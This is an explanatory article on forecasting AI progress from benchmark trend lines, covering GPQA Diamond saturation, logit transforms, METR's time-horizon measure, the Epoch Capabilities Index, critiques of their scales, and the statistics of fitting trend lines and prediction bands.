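# Forecasting AI progress from benchmark trend lines, and detecting when a trend changes

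## What a benchmark trend line is

A benchmark trend line is a straight line through the best test scores that AI models have reached over time. Forecasters extend the line to estimate how well later models will do, and compare each new score with it for signs that progress has sped up or slowed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, treats extending trend lines as one of four main ways to forecast AI with numbers, along with expert surveys, prediction markets, and models based on the growth of computing power.

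Two nonprofit organisations, METR and Epoch AI, publish many of the measurements. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. Its best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI started in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on machine learning models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. It now also tests new models itself, keeps public databases, and combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses free access to their models. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the ECI.

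### Benchmarks and frontier models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. A typical example, GPQA Diamond, consists of 198 graduate-level science questions, each with four possible answers. Its makers kept a question only if expert checkers answered it correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. The model reasons in writing and ends with a letter, which a program compares with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a public table of results last updated in September 2026, covers 138 models.

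Most of those 138 are of little use for a trend line, because companies release small, cheap models alongside their strongest ones. Forecasters usually keep only the frontier models, which here means models that scored higher at release than every model before them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) calls these "SOTA on release", for state of the art. Whether a model qualifies depends on the measure. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set a record on Vals AI's table in February 2026, but it scored below two earlier OpenAI models on the ECI.

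### Why one benchmark traces an S-curve

Scores on a single benchmark do not rise in a straight line for long. The table below pairs some of Vals AI's scores on GPQA Diamond with release dates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release | Score | Points gained per month since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 50.3% | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 73.2% | 3.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 84.1% | 2.8 |
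| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 91.7% | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 95.5% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 95.2% | −0.1 |

The older GPT-3.5 scored 30.6%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. So scores stayed near the guessing rate at first, then climbed steeply, then flattened near the top.

The steep part of the table coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them to do this largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Such models are involved in both recent changes in the pace of progress, in 2024 and 2026.

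The S-shape itself needs no such event. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe it with the logistic function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α sets how quickly the score climbs as capability grows. If α = 1 and capability rises in steps of two units, from four units below the difficulty to four above it, the score goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps each add 38 points, while the first and last add only 10. Models with quite different capabilities can therefore get nearly the same score, close to 0% if they are all far below the difficulty or close to 100% if they are all far above it. The range can be narrower on real benchmarks, because guessing gets about 25% on four-option multiple choice and mistakes in the answer key can keep the top score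 below 100%.

People misread this curve both as exponential growth and as evidence that AI progress is slowing. The essay *Large language models are not improving exponentially*, from March 2026, examines charts in which the business professor Ethan Mollick fitted exponential curves to percentage scores. One of the curves, for a benchmark that compares AI work with that of human experts, doubled every 237 days and had reached 87% by early March, so it would pass 100% in late April, which is impossible. The essay is right that this rules out an exponential as a long-run description of any percentage score. But it also treats the flattening on GPQA Diamond, taken at face value, as evidence that AI improvement itself is slowing. This does not follow, because scores flatten near a ceiling whether the models' underlying ability is growing slowly, steadily or ever faster.

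In the last two rows of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol are a quarter of a percentage point apart on GPQA Diamond, with the older model ahead. On the ECI, which also includes harder tests, Epoch AI scores the newer model 6.5 points higher (161.1 against 154.6), and the 90% confidence intervals do not overlap. The ECI frontier has lately risen by about 14 points a year, so the GPQA Diamond scores do not reflect a difference equal to more than five months of progress.

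A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with the index e^(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap, the amount it could easily vary by chance. The index approaches 1 as the leading models become impossible to tell apart.

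On Vals AI's table, the top five scores run from 95.5% down to 93.9%, a gap of 1.5 points. The researchers count a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few very large benchmarks do not dominate their comparison. For GPQA Diamond, that means about 14 questions and a standard error of 8.4 points. R is then 0.18 and the index is 0.97, well above the 0.9 threshold for their top category. This reduction in test size is severe, but even with all 198 questions counted, the standard error is 2.3 points, which is still larger than the gap.

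Akhtar and colleagues found an index of 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 language benchmarks they examined. That probably overstates how many are saturated in the strict sense, because the index measures only how close the top models' scores are to each other. Scores can also be close together far below the ceiling, which the researchers call stagnation, and a new kind of model may then spread them out again. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated and larger ones less so. Keeping test questions secret made no detectable difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did this.

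The steep part of the curve is short, which is a practical problem for forecasters. Ho and colleagues point out that models improve so fast that they spend little time in the range where scores on a given benchmark distinguish them. Scores on GPQA Diamond, for example, rose from 50% to 92% in eighteen months. A trend line that covers many years therefore needs a scale that covers a wider range of ability than a single benchmark does.

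### Logarithmic axes and doubling times

METR's time horizon has no built-in maximum. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimates it at 2 seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025, a 3,300-fold increase. On a linear axis that fits o3, GPT-2 and its immediate successors would sit on the bottom edge, and readers couldn't see how fast they had been improving.

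A logarithmic axis solves this by showing equal ratios as equal distances. The step from one minute to two is as long as the step from one hour to two. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals climbs the same distance in each interval, so its graph is a straight line. Plotting the logarithm of the quantity on an ordinary axis has the same effect, because every doubling adds the same amount to the logarithm. When Kwa and colleagues did this, they found that the time horizon had doubled about every 207 days (seven months) since 2019.

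The slope of such a line is easiest to state as a doubling time, and converting it to a yearly rate takes one line of arithmetic. A year holds 12/7, or about 1.71, periods of seven months. Two to the power of 1.71 is about 3.3, so a quantity that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year. For a doubling time of d months the general formula is:

growth per year = 2^(12/d)

Small differences in the doubling time, d, have a large effect on growth. If d is four months instead of seven, the yearly factor is 8. Even rounding d matters over a few years. An update from METR (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and again calls it seven months. At 196 days, growth is 3.6-fold a year and 48-fold over three years, compared with 35-fold over three years at a full seven months.

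A straight line on a logarithmic axis means exponential growth. If the line bends upward, the doubling time is shrinking, which is a much stronger claim than "AI is improving exponentially". The ECI can be plotted without a logarithm because its frontier has risen by a roughly constant number of points a year for long stretches. On that plot, a steeper line means more points a year.

### From the line to a forecast

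In the simplest version of the method, a forecaster plots the best score at each release date, using a scale on which the points fall roughly in a straight line. The forecaster then draws the line and extends it, either to a future date to predict the score or to a score of interest to predict when it will be reached.

Suppose we want to predict when a model will reach a time horizon of one working month, which Kwa and colleagues set at 167 hours. Starting from o3's 110 minutes in April 2025, the horizon has to grow 91-fold, or about 6.5 doublings. At seven months per doubling, that takes just under four years, until early 2029. The paper's range, from a fit to all its models, was mid-2028 to mid-2031. Our estimate is near the early end partly because it starts from o3, which was above the long-run trend line. With a doubling time of four months, the same calculation gives mid-2027.

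This calculation leaves out computing power, research staff, money and training methods. It assumes only that scores will keep rising as they have, whatever the reason. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation "naive" because it omits the drivers of the trend, any of which might weaken. Sarma and colleagues note that extrapolation assumes continuity and so cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau.

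Leaving out causes has an advantage, though, because forecasts that model them need inputs that nobody knows well. One influential family of these forecasts starts from estimates of the human brain's computing power, which differ by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to such inputs can move the predicted date by decades. A trend line needs only dates and scores, and anyone can check it against the next release.

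### What the line can answer

A benchmark trend line forecasts only what score future models will reach. It doesn't forecast what a model with that score can do or what effect it will have on the world, though people arguing about AI forecasts often fail to separate these three questions.

Inferring an ability from a score requires separate evidence, and the two differ more than the names of the measures suggest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an eight-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do any eight-hour piece of an employee's work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear goal that a program can check. The human completion times come from skilled people who are new to the task, as a newly hired contractor would be.

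That last condition matters a lot. In a small experiment on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems as the people who maintained the code, and that the models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a newcomer eight hours might take an insider about half an hour to an hour and a half. A horizon is also only a rough boundary between what a model can and cannot do. METR gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of an hour and a half to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

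An AI system's effects on the world depend on more than its ability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its release. A dangerous capability can do damage even when only a few people have access to it.

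## Scales on which AI progress can be plotted as a line

Whether AI progress looks like a straight line depends on the vertical axis. A raw percentage is a poor choice of axis because it can't exceed 100. For example, a straight line through GPT-4o's and o3's scores on GPQA Diamond passes 100% in September 2025, five months after o3's release.

### The logit transform

A common repair is to plot the logit of the score:

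logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the fraction of questions that a model answers correctly, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of a correct answer. At 50% the odds are even and the logit is 0. At 88% the logit is 2, and at 98% it is 4. The logit has no maximum, so a line on this axis never reaches an impossible score. If a score follows the S-shaped logistic function, its logit equals α(C − D), so steady growth in capability produces steady growth in the logit even while the percentage flattens.

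On the logit axis, the line through GPT-4o and o3 rises by 0.15 a month. Extending it gives these predictions for three later models:

| Model | Months after o3 | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7 | 94% | 91.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 96% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 | 98% | 95.2% |

The prediction for Gemini 3.1 Pro is very close. The prediction for GPT-5.6 Sol is only three percentage points too high, but that equals about six months of progress on the logit axis. The logit transform assumes that a perfect score is attainable, but mistakes in the answer key can prevent one. Luck also matters more near the top. One extra correct answer out of 198 moves the logit by 0.02 at a score of 50% and by 0.12 at 95.5%.

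The bottom of the scale has a similar problem, because a model that guesses at random among four options gets a logit of −1.1. Forecasters can first rescale the scores to run from the guessing rate to the highest attainable score, but they have to estimate that highest score. The transform also straightens the curve without extending the range of ability the benchmark can measure. A model that answers every question correctly has an infinite logit, however far its ability exceeds what the test requires.

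### METR's time horizon

METR covers a wider range of difficulty by using tasks of very different lengths and measuring difficulty by how long people take. Kwa and colleagues began with a set of 170 tasks, which METR has since revised and enlarged. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from a list of four files, takes three seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a tool that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

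Kwa and colleagues got most of these times from more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. They discarded the failures and took the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours. METR's researchers estimate the length of tasks that have no successful timed attempt, which now include most long tasks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

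METR then runs each model six times on every task (about eight times in the original study), with the same instructions and tools the humans had. It scores every run as a success or a failure. For tasks that produce a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at the level humans reached.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to task length:

P(success) = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), and t is the time the task takes a human. For each model, the fit chooses the values of h and β that make the model's observed successes and failures most probable. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly the predicted success rate falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives less weight to each task in a group of similar tasks, so that twenty variations on one puzzle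 do not dominate the result.

A small example with invented results shows how this works. Suppose a model attempts four tasks six times each:

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Success rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 83% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 67% | 64% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 33% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 17% | 16% |

The results are symmetrical around two hours, the midpoint between one hour and four hours on a logarithmic axis. The time horizon is therefore two hours, although none of the tasks is that long. The best-fitting β is about 0.81. If a later model had the same success rates on tasks four times as long, its curve would have the same shape but lie further to the right, and its horizon would be eight hours, which is two doublings.

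The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For 80% in the example, this is 120 minutes × (1/4)^(1/0.81), or about 22 minutes. Real models show a similar gap. Kwa and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon at 59 minutes for 50% success and about 15 minutes for 80%. Horizons for higher success rates are more doubtful. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, argues that the 80% horizons are about ten times too long because METR's model ignores differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length.

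Since a single curve is fitted to all the tasks, results on very easy tasks can move the horizon in odd ways. When METR (2026) edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. The horizon fell because the fitted curve became steeper once the failures on easy tasks were removed. Using other reasonable curves changed the model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5. The choice of tasks has a larger effect, often a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

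These errors affect a trend line less than they affect a single model's score. If the tasks happen to be easy, every model's horizon rises, which moves the whole line up but leaves its slope about the same. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope than in any one horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI gets its range by combining many benchmarks, and it needs no human times. The method comes from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its central equation is the logistic function again, now with labels for the model and the benchmark:

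score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Each model m has a single capability, C_m, that applies to every benchmark, while each benchmark b has its own difficulty, D_b, and slope, α_b. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals the model's capability.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 points on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, so a model needs about 35 more points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80%. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and the same improvement takes about 13 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of nearly equal capability better, but over a narrower range of capability.

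Most models have been tested on only a few of the benchmarks, so the method relies on some models having benchmarks in common. Suppose models A and B score 50% and 88% on an easy benchmark. With a slope of 1, B is two units more capable than A. Now suppose B and a newer model, C, score 27% and 73% on a hard benchmark, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although A and C have no benchmark in common. The hard benchmark is also three units harder than the easy one, so A should score about 5% on it.

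In practice the slopes are unknown too, and the scores contain noise, so more links are needed. Ho and colleagues used 179 models and 38 benchmarks, and left out models with scores on three or fewer. They had 1,324 scores, 19% of the 6,802 they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark. That was still about five scores for each number they had to estimate. A computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

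The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so when the frontier rises in a nearly straight line over time, that line does not come from an assumption of steady progress.

The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, however, so somebody has to choose them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions, because the equation uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old benchmark of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero point is arbitrary, a score of 150 does not mean 15% more capability than 130, just as 23°C is not 15% hotter than 20°C.

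The current version of the index uses Bayesian statistics to give each model a best estimate and a range of plausible values. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to qualify. The two anchor models have no uncertainty because their values are fixed by definition, and every other model's range describes its position relative to them. Anthropic keeps an internal version, the AECI, that adds the company's own benchmarks.

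Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per model is a simplification. On SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than their capability scores predicted. On GeoBench, which requires interpreting images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. But on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation accounted for 81% of the variation on average, so a single number captures most of the difference between models.

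### Converting between the two scales

The two scales come from different data, but they largely agree. Ho and colleagues took models that had both a capability score and a METR time horizon, fitted a line to about 60% of them, and checked it on the rest. The result was:

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The horizon is in minutes and C is in the paper's original units. For GPT-5, where C is 2.65, the formula gives about three hours, compared with METR's figure of 2 hours 17 minutes. Capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). The logit of GPQA Diamond scores alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

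Because C is inside an exponential, equal steps in capability multiply the horizon by equal factors. A straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. The capability frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so the horizon should grow by this factor each year:

exp(3.69 × 0.55) = exp(2.03) ≈ 7.6

The −4.58 cancels out because it affects the start and end of the year equally. The doubling time is ln 2 / 2.03 = 0.34 years, or about four months. The paper's main text gives about five months, but a footnote with this calculation gives four. The 95% confidence interval for the capability trend, 0.45 to 0.67 units a year, corresponds to doubling times of 5.0 to 3.4 months.

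METR's own estimate for models released since 2023, using its revised tasks, is 131 days, or 4.3 months. This is only partly an independent check, because the 3.69 in the formula comes from METR's horizons.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the original scale and 20 points apart on the public ECI scale, so one unit is about 24 points, and progress of 0.55 units a year is about 13 points a year. One doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* gives a rounder figure of 5 points as of the index's launch.

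### Are the intervals equal?

Saying that progress has doubled in speed requires a scale with equal intervals, where one unit is the same amount everywhere on the scale, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal intervals, and that the straight ECI line and the exponential time-horizon curve are essentially the same trend plotted on two axes.

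The intervals on the ECI depend on the choice of the logistic function. With a slope of 1, a rise in benchmark score from 50% to 73% counts as one unit, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%, but only because the function has that shape. We can't tell from the data which function is right. Lewis notes that when Ho and colleagues replaced the logistic function with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was practically the same, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868.

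Lewis concedes that this choice hardly changes the broad trend. The assumption that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness, is a more serious problem. If the shapes can differ, the scores still determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

Taking the minutes in time horizons literally as a measure of progress leads to strange conclusions, even though they seem like a natural unit. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so measured in minutes, that one update was a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons may grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as a task gets harder for them. In that case, the logarithm of the horizon would be a better measure of ability, and Opus 4.6 would be ahead of Opus 4.5 by 1.3 doublings.

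Even doublings of the time horizon may not be equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty for the models barely rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

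Epoch AI holds that the ECI is linear, and that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. One of its own results fits badly with this. Ho and colleagues' method made the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 possibly twice as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but many people had found the later jump less impressive. The researchers suggested that the many releases in between had made GPT-5 seem less impressive, or that sparse data made the early scores unreliable. Lewis argues instead that the scale's intervals never measured impressiveness.

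How much AI progress appears to speed up depends on the scale. Suppose the frontier rises from 130 to 140 ECI points in one year and from 140 to 160 in the next, and the time horizon doubles every 5 points. The second year's gain is twice the first in ECI points. If the time horizon started at 10 minutes, it grows by 30 minutes in the first year and 600 in the second, which is 20 times as much. A scale that compressed the upper range enough could make the two gains equal.

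Some claims are unaffected by any such change of scale. The order of the models stays the same, and so does the date on which a model first outscored o3. A forecast that the ECI will reach a certain value next year is also unaffected, because anyone can check it in the forecaster's original units.

A smooth rescaling also preserves the ratio between the slopes just before and just after a sudden change, because it multiplies both by the same number. If progress in the example abruptly doubles in speed at 140 points, the horizon gains twice as many minutes per day just after the change as it did just before. The ratio of 20 appears only when we compare whole years, because the horizon keeps growing faster as it gets longer.

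A critic can therefore dismiss a sharp bend in the line only by showing that the scale itself bends at that score. Lewis suspects that this happened in 2024, when newer tests that suited reasoning models replaced older ones. Researchers can check this against other measures. The equal-interval objection is much stronger against comparisons between distant periods or gradual changes. In those cases, "twice as fast" means only twice as fast on that scale.

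### Which score marks a dangerous ability?

Even a scale with equal intervals would not show which score to worry about. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we’ll build smarter-than-human AI?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, accepts that extending a steady line by a year or two often works. But it argues that nobody knows what a model with a given score will be able to do. Its example is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity follows a smooth trend, but nobody can use it to work out in advance how well a model will play chess, let alone at what point a model could kill everyone.

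The time horizon is a partial answer, because its unit is human work. Kwa and colleagues chose a horizon of one month as their threshold partly because new employees start to be productive after about that long. But the unit gets vaguer as the horizon grows. In a note for METR (2026), Kwa pointed out that most projects lasting months involve working with other people, which none of METR's tasks do. A three-year horizon could mean that a model can do a three-year project entirely alone or only with regular feedback from a manager, and no task in the suite tests which.

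Uncertainty about the horizon at which a dangerous ability would appear can be converted into uncertainty about the date. If the ability could appear anywhere within a hundredfold range of horizons, that range contains 6.6 doublings, which take 2.2 years if the doubling time is four months and almost four years if it is seven. Anyone who accepts that the line will continue and that the threshold is in that range has to accept the corresponding range of dates.

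The critic can still object that the hundredfold range is a guess. The evidence that one score predicts other abilities comes from comparing benchmarks, and those benchmarks do not cover the abilities that people fear most. If no model has yet shown an ability, the trend line cannot tell us the score at which it would appear. Once a model has shown a dangerous ability, its score is a useful marker, and the trend can help estimate when cheaper or openly available models will reach that score.

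### Do the tasks resemble real work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, partly because a program can check the results. Kwa and colleagues point out that no task involves other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and a single mistake rarely makes the whole attempt fail. The environment usually stays the same unless the model changes it.

The researchers also checked the tasks of a minute or longer for 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty or the need to coordinate in real time. The average task had 3.2 of these features and none had more than 8, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each additional feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length alone would predict.

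In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin observes that no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and thinks this should have been the headline result. He is also almost certain that the human times are too long and therefore inflate the models' horizons. His reasons are that METR recruited people largely through its employees' professional networks, obtained only about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour. METR offered bonuses for speed, but the main one went only to the fastest person. He also cites the slowness of outside contractors on METR's own code.

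The usual defence is that only the slope matters. If every human time is five times too long, so is every horizon, and the doubling time does not change. Witkin replies that the error probably grows with task length, because an expert can save little on a task that takes a minute but may save hours on one that takes a day. More accurate timings would then shorten long tasks by a larger factor than short ones, which would lengthen the doubling time.

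An error in METR's task times that grows with task length would change the slope, but the effect is limited. Suppose the times are correct for one-minute tasks and the error grows by a constant factor with each doubling in length, until the times for eight-hour tasks are ten times too long. Correcting them would shorten the distance between one minute and eight hours on a logarithmic axis by 37%, so a doubling time of seven months would become about eleven months. Growth would be considerably slower but still exponential.

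*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how uncertain human times affect METR's results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less stable, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the doubling time. Kwa's note raises a related worry from a colleague, Tom Cunningham: because most of the longest tasks have only estimated times, a consistent error in the estimates could distort measurements of how much progress sped up in 2025.

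Kwa and colleagues found no sign that messiness slows the trend. On tasks of less than an hour, success rates had risen by 40 percentage points since January 2023 in both the tidier and the messier half. METR later found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons differed widely. According to Kwa's note, horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research. Critics who say the tasks are unrealistic therefore have a strong case about the height of the line but a weaker one about its slope.

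METR's line could steepen without an equal improvement in work that needs judgment, because developers train models by rewarding success on tasks that a program can check, and METR's tasks are of this kind. Kwa acknowledges that this training makes it hard to design checkable tasks that do not overstate performance on real work.

METR has begun to test such work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress on the abilities needed for AI research, but also growing difficulty in measuring them. The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In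 another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than humans did. These results show that models are weaker at this work, but because they come from one round of tests, they don't show how quickly models are improving.

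## Fitting the line and turning it into a forecast

Two forecasters can fit different lines to the same scores because they include different models, start in different years or choose different curves. On the ECI, most of these choices change the slope by a point or two a year, but leaving out a single early model can raise it by two thirds.

### Which models count

Epoch AI and METR normally fit trend lines only to frontier models, meaning those that set a record, which leaves them with few data points. For its April 2026 comparison of curves, Epoch AI also prepared the data in three other ways. The first keeps the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The second uses the best score available on each day, so a model counts once for every day it holds the record. The third joins each record to the next with a straight line and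 takes a value from that line for every day.

Epoch AI added the interpolated version because more frequent releases can look like faster progress. If companies release a model every month instead of every six months, the best public score is less out of date on average. The daily maximum then rises faster for a while, even if the technology is improving no faster than before.

The choice of rule affects the slope. In a table of ECI scores that Epoch AI published with data from 1 September 2026, nine reasoning models set records between September 2024 and December 2025. The slope is 13.1 points a year through the nine records, 13.8 through the daily maximum and 12.4 through the interpolated values. When extended to November 2026, the three lines are about a point apart. A rule that keeps only main releases would probably drop o1-mini, the first of the nine, and the slope through the other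 eight is 11.8.

The same table shows that a single model can greatly change the slope of a line through record-setters. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and topped the index for about a year. According to Epoch AI, no later model has led for much more than three months. GPT-4 is therefore the earliest of the ten record-setting models without reasoning by almost a year. The line through all ten rises by 6.4 points a year. Without GPT-4, it rises by 10.8, which would make the later speed-up with reasoning models look much smaller.

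An early score that is too high also distorts the fit by removing later models from the list of record-setting models. GPT-4's best estimate is 126.2, but its 90% range runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were 128.2, neither Claude 3 Opus nor GPT-4 Turbo would have set a record, and the slope through the remaining eight models would be 4.7. Using the daily maximum doesn't fix this, since GPT-4 alone would supply 352 of the 716 days. It is better to refit the line many times on resampled data and report the range of slopes.

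Forecasters also have to decide whether to fit the line to the whole industry's records or to one company's. In a November 2026 comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist separates the ECI records by company. OpenAI's line steepened in 2024, but Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. For a while the industry's line was nearly the same as OpenAI's, so a forecast of Anthropic's next model from the industry line would have used OpenAI's slope.

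### Where the line starts, and on what scale

Fitting the line over a longer period gives more data points and a more precise slope if progress was steady throughout. If the rate changed, the line averages two different periods and describes neither well. For example, METR's doubling time drops from 196 days to 131 when the fit starts in 2023 instead of 2019.

On the ECI, the starting date can affect the slope less than it should. A single line through all the industry's records from GPT-4 to December 2025 rises by 12.8 points a year, close to the 13.1 for reasoning models alone. But the record jumped by 6.6 points in less than three months when o1-mini replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a single line includes that jump in the steady climb. Starting in September 2024 avoids this, but people chose that date after seeing where the trend changed, so the remaining points fit a line more closely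 than a forecaster should expect future points to.

Fitting the curve to minutes or to their logarithms changes how much each model counts. Least squares penalises large misses heavily, so the misses should be of similar size all along the line. A 20% error on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon is 144 minutes, which is longer than o3's entire horizon. A curve fitted in minutes would therefore depend almost entirely on the last few models. On a log scale, a 20% error counts the same for every model.

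### The least-squares line and its band

The least-squares line is the one that makes the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible, where a residual is the distance between a model's score and the line. With release dates x, scores y, and their averages x̄ and ȳ, its slope is:

b = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

The line passes through the average date and the average score, so the forecast for any date x is:

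forecast = ȳ + b(x − x̄)

The first and last models have so much influence on the slope because the formula for b weights each score in proportion to its distance from the average date. Among the nine reasoning models, o3 is slightly further from the line than o1-mini, but it was released near the middle of the period. Dropping o3 changes the slope from 13.1 to 13.2, while dropping o1-mini changes it to 11.8.

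To put a range around the forecast, we first need the typical size of a residual:

s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2))

Here n is the number of models. The division is by n − 2 because the fit has already used the data to choose two numbers, the height and the slope of the line. The prediction band for a new model released on date x is then:

forecast ± q × s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

The sum runs over the models in the fit. The multiplier q comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for estimating s from a small sample. For a 90% band, q is 1.89 with nine models and falls towards 1.64 as the number of models grows.

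Each term under the square root is a separate source of error. The 1 is the new model's own scatter around the line, which would remain even if we knew the line perfectly. The 1/n is the uncertainty about the line's height. The last term is the uncertainty about its slope, and it grows with distance from the average date because an error in slope shifts the line more the further we move from that date.

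A confidence interval for the slope answers a narrower question, and its formula leaves out the new model's scatter:

b ± q × s / √Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

With hundreds of models, this interval would shrink almost to nothing, but the prediction band would not, because the next model would still fall about as far from the line as earlier ones had. A forecast range drawn by extending only the highest and lowest plausible slopes leaves out this scatter, so new results will fall outside it too often.

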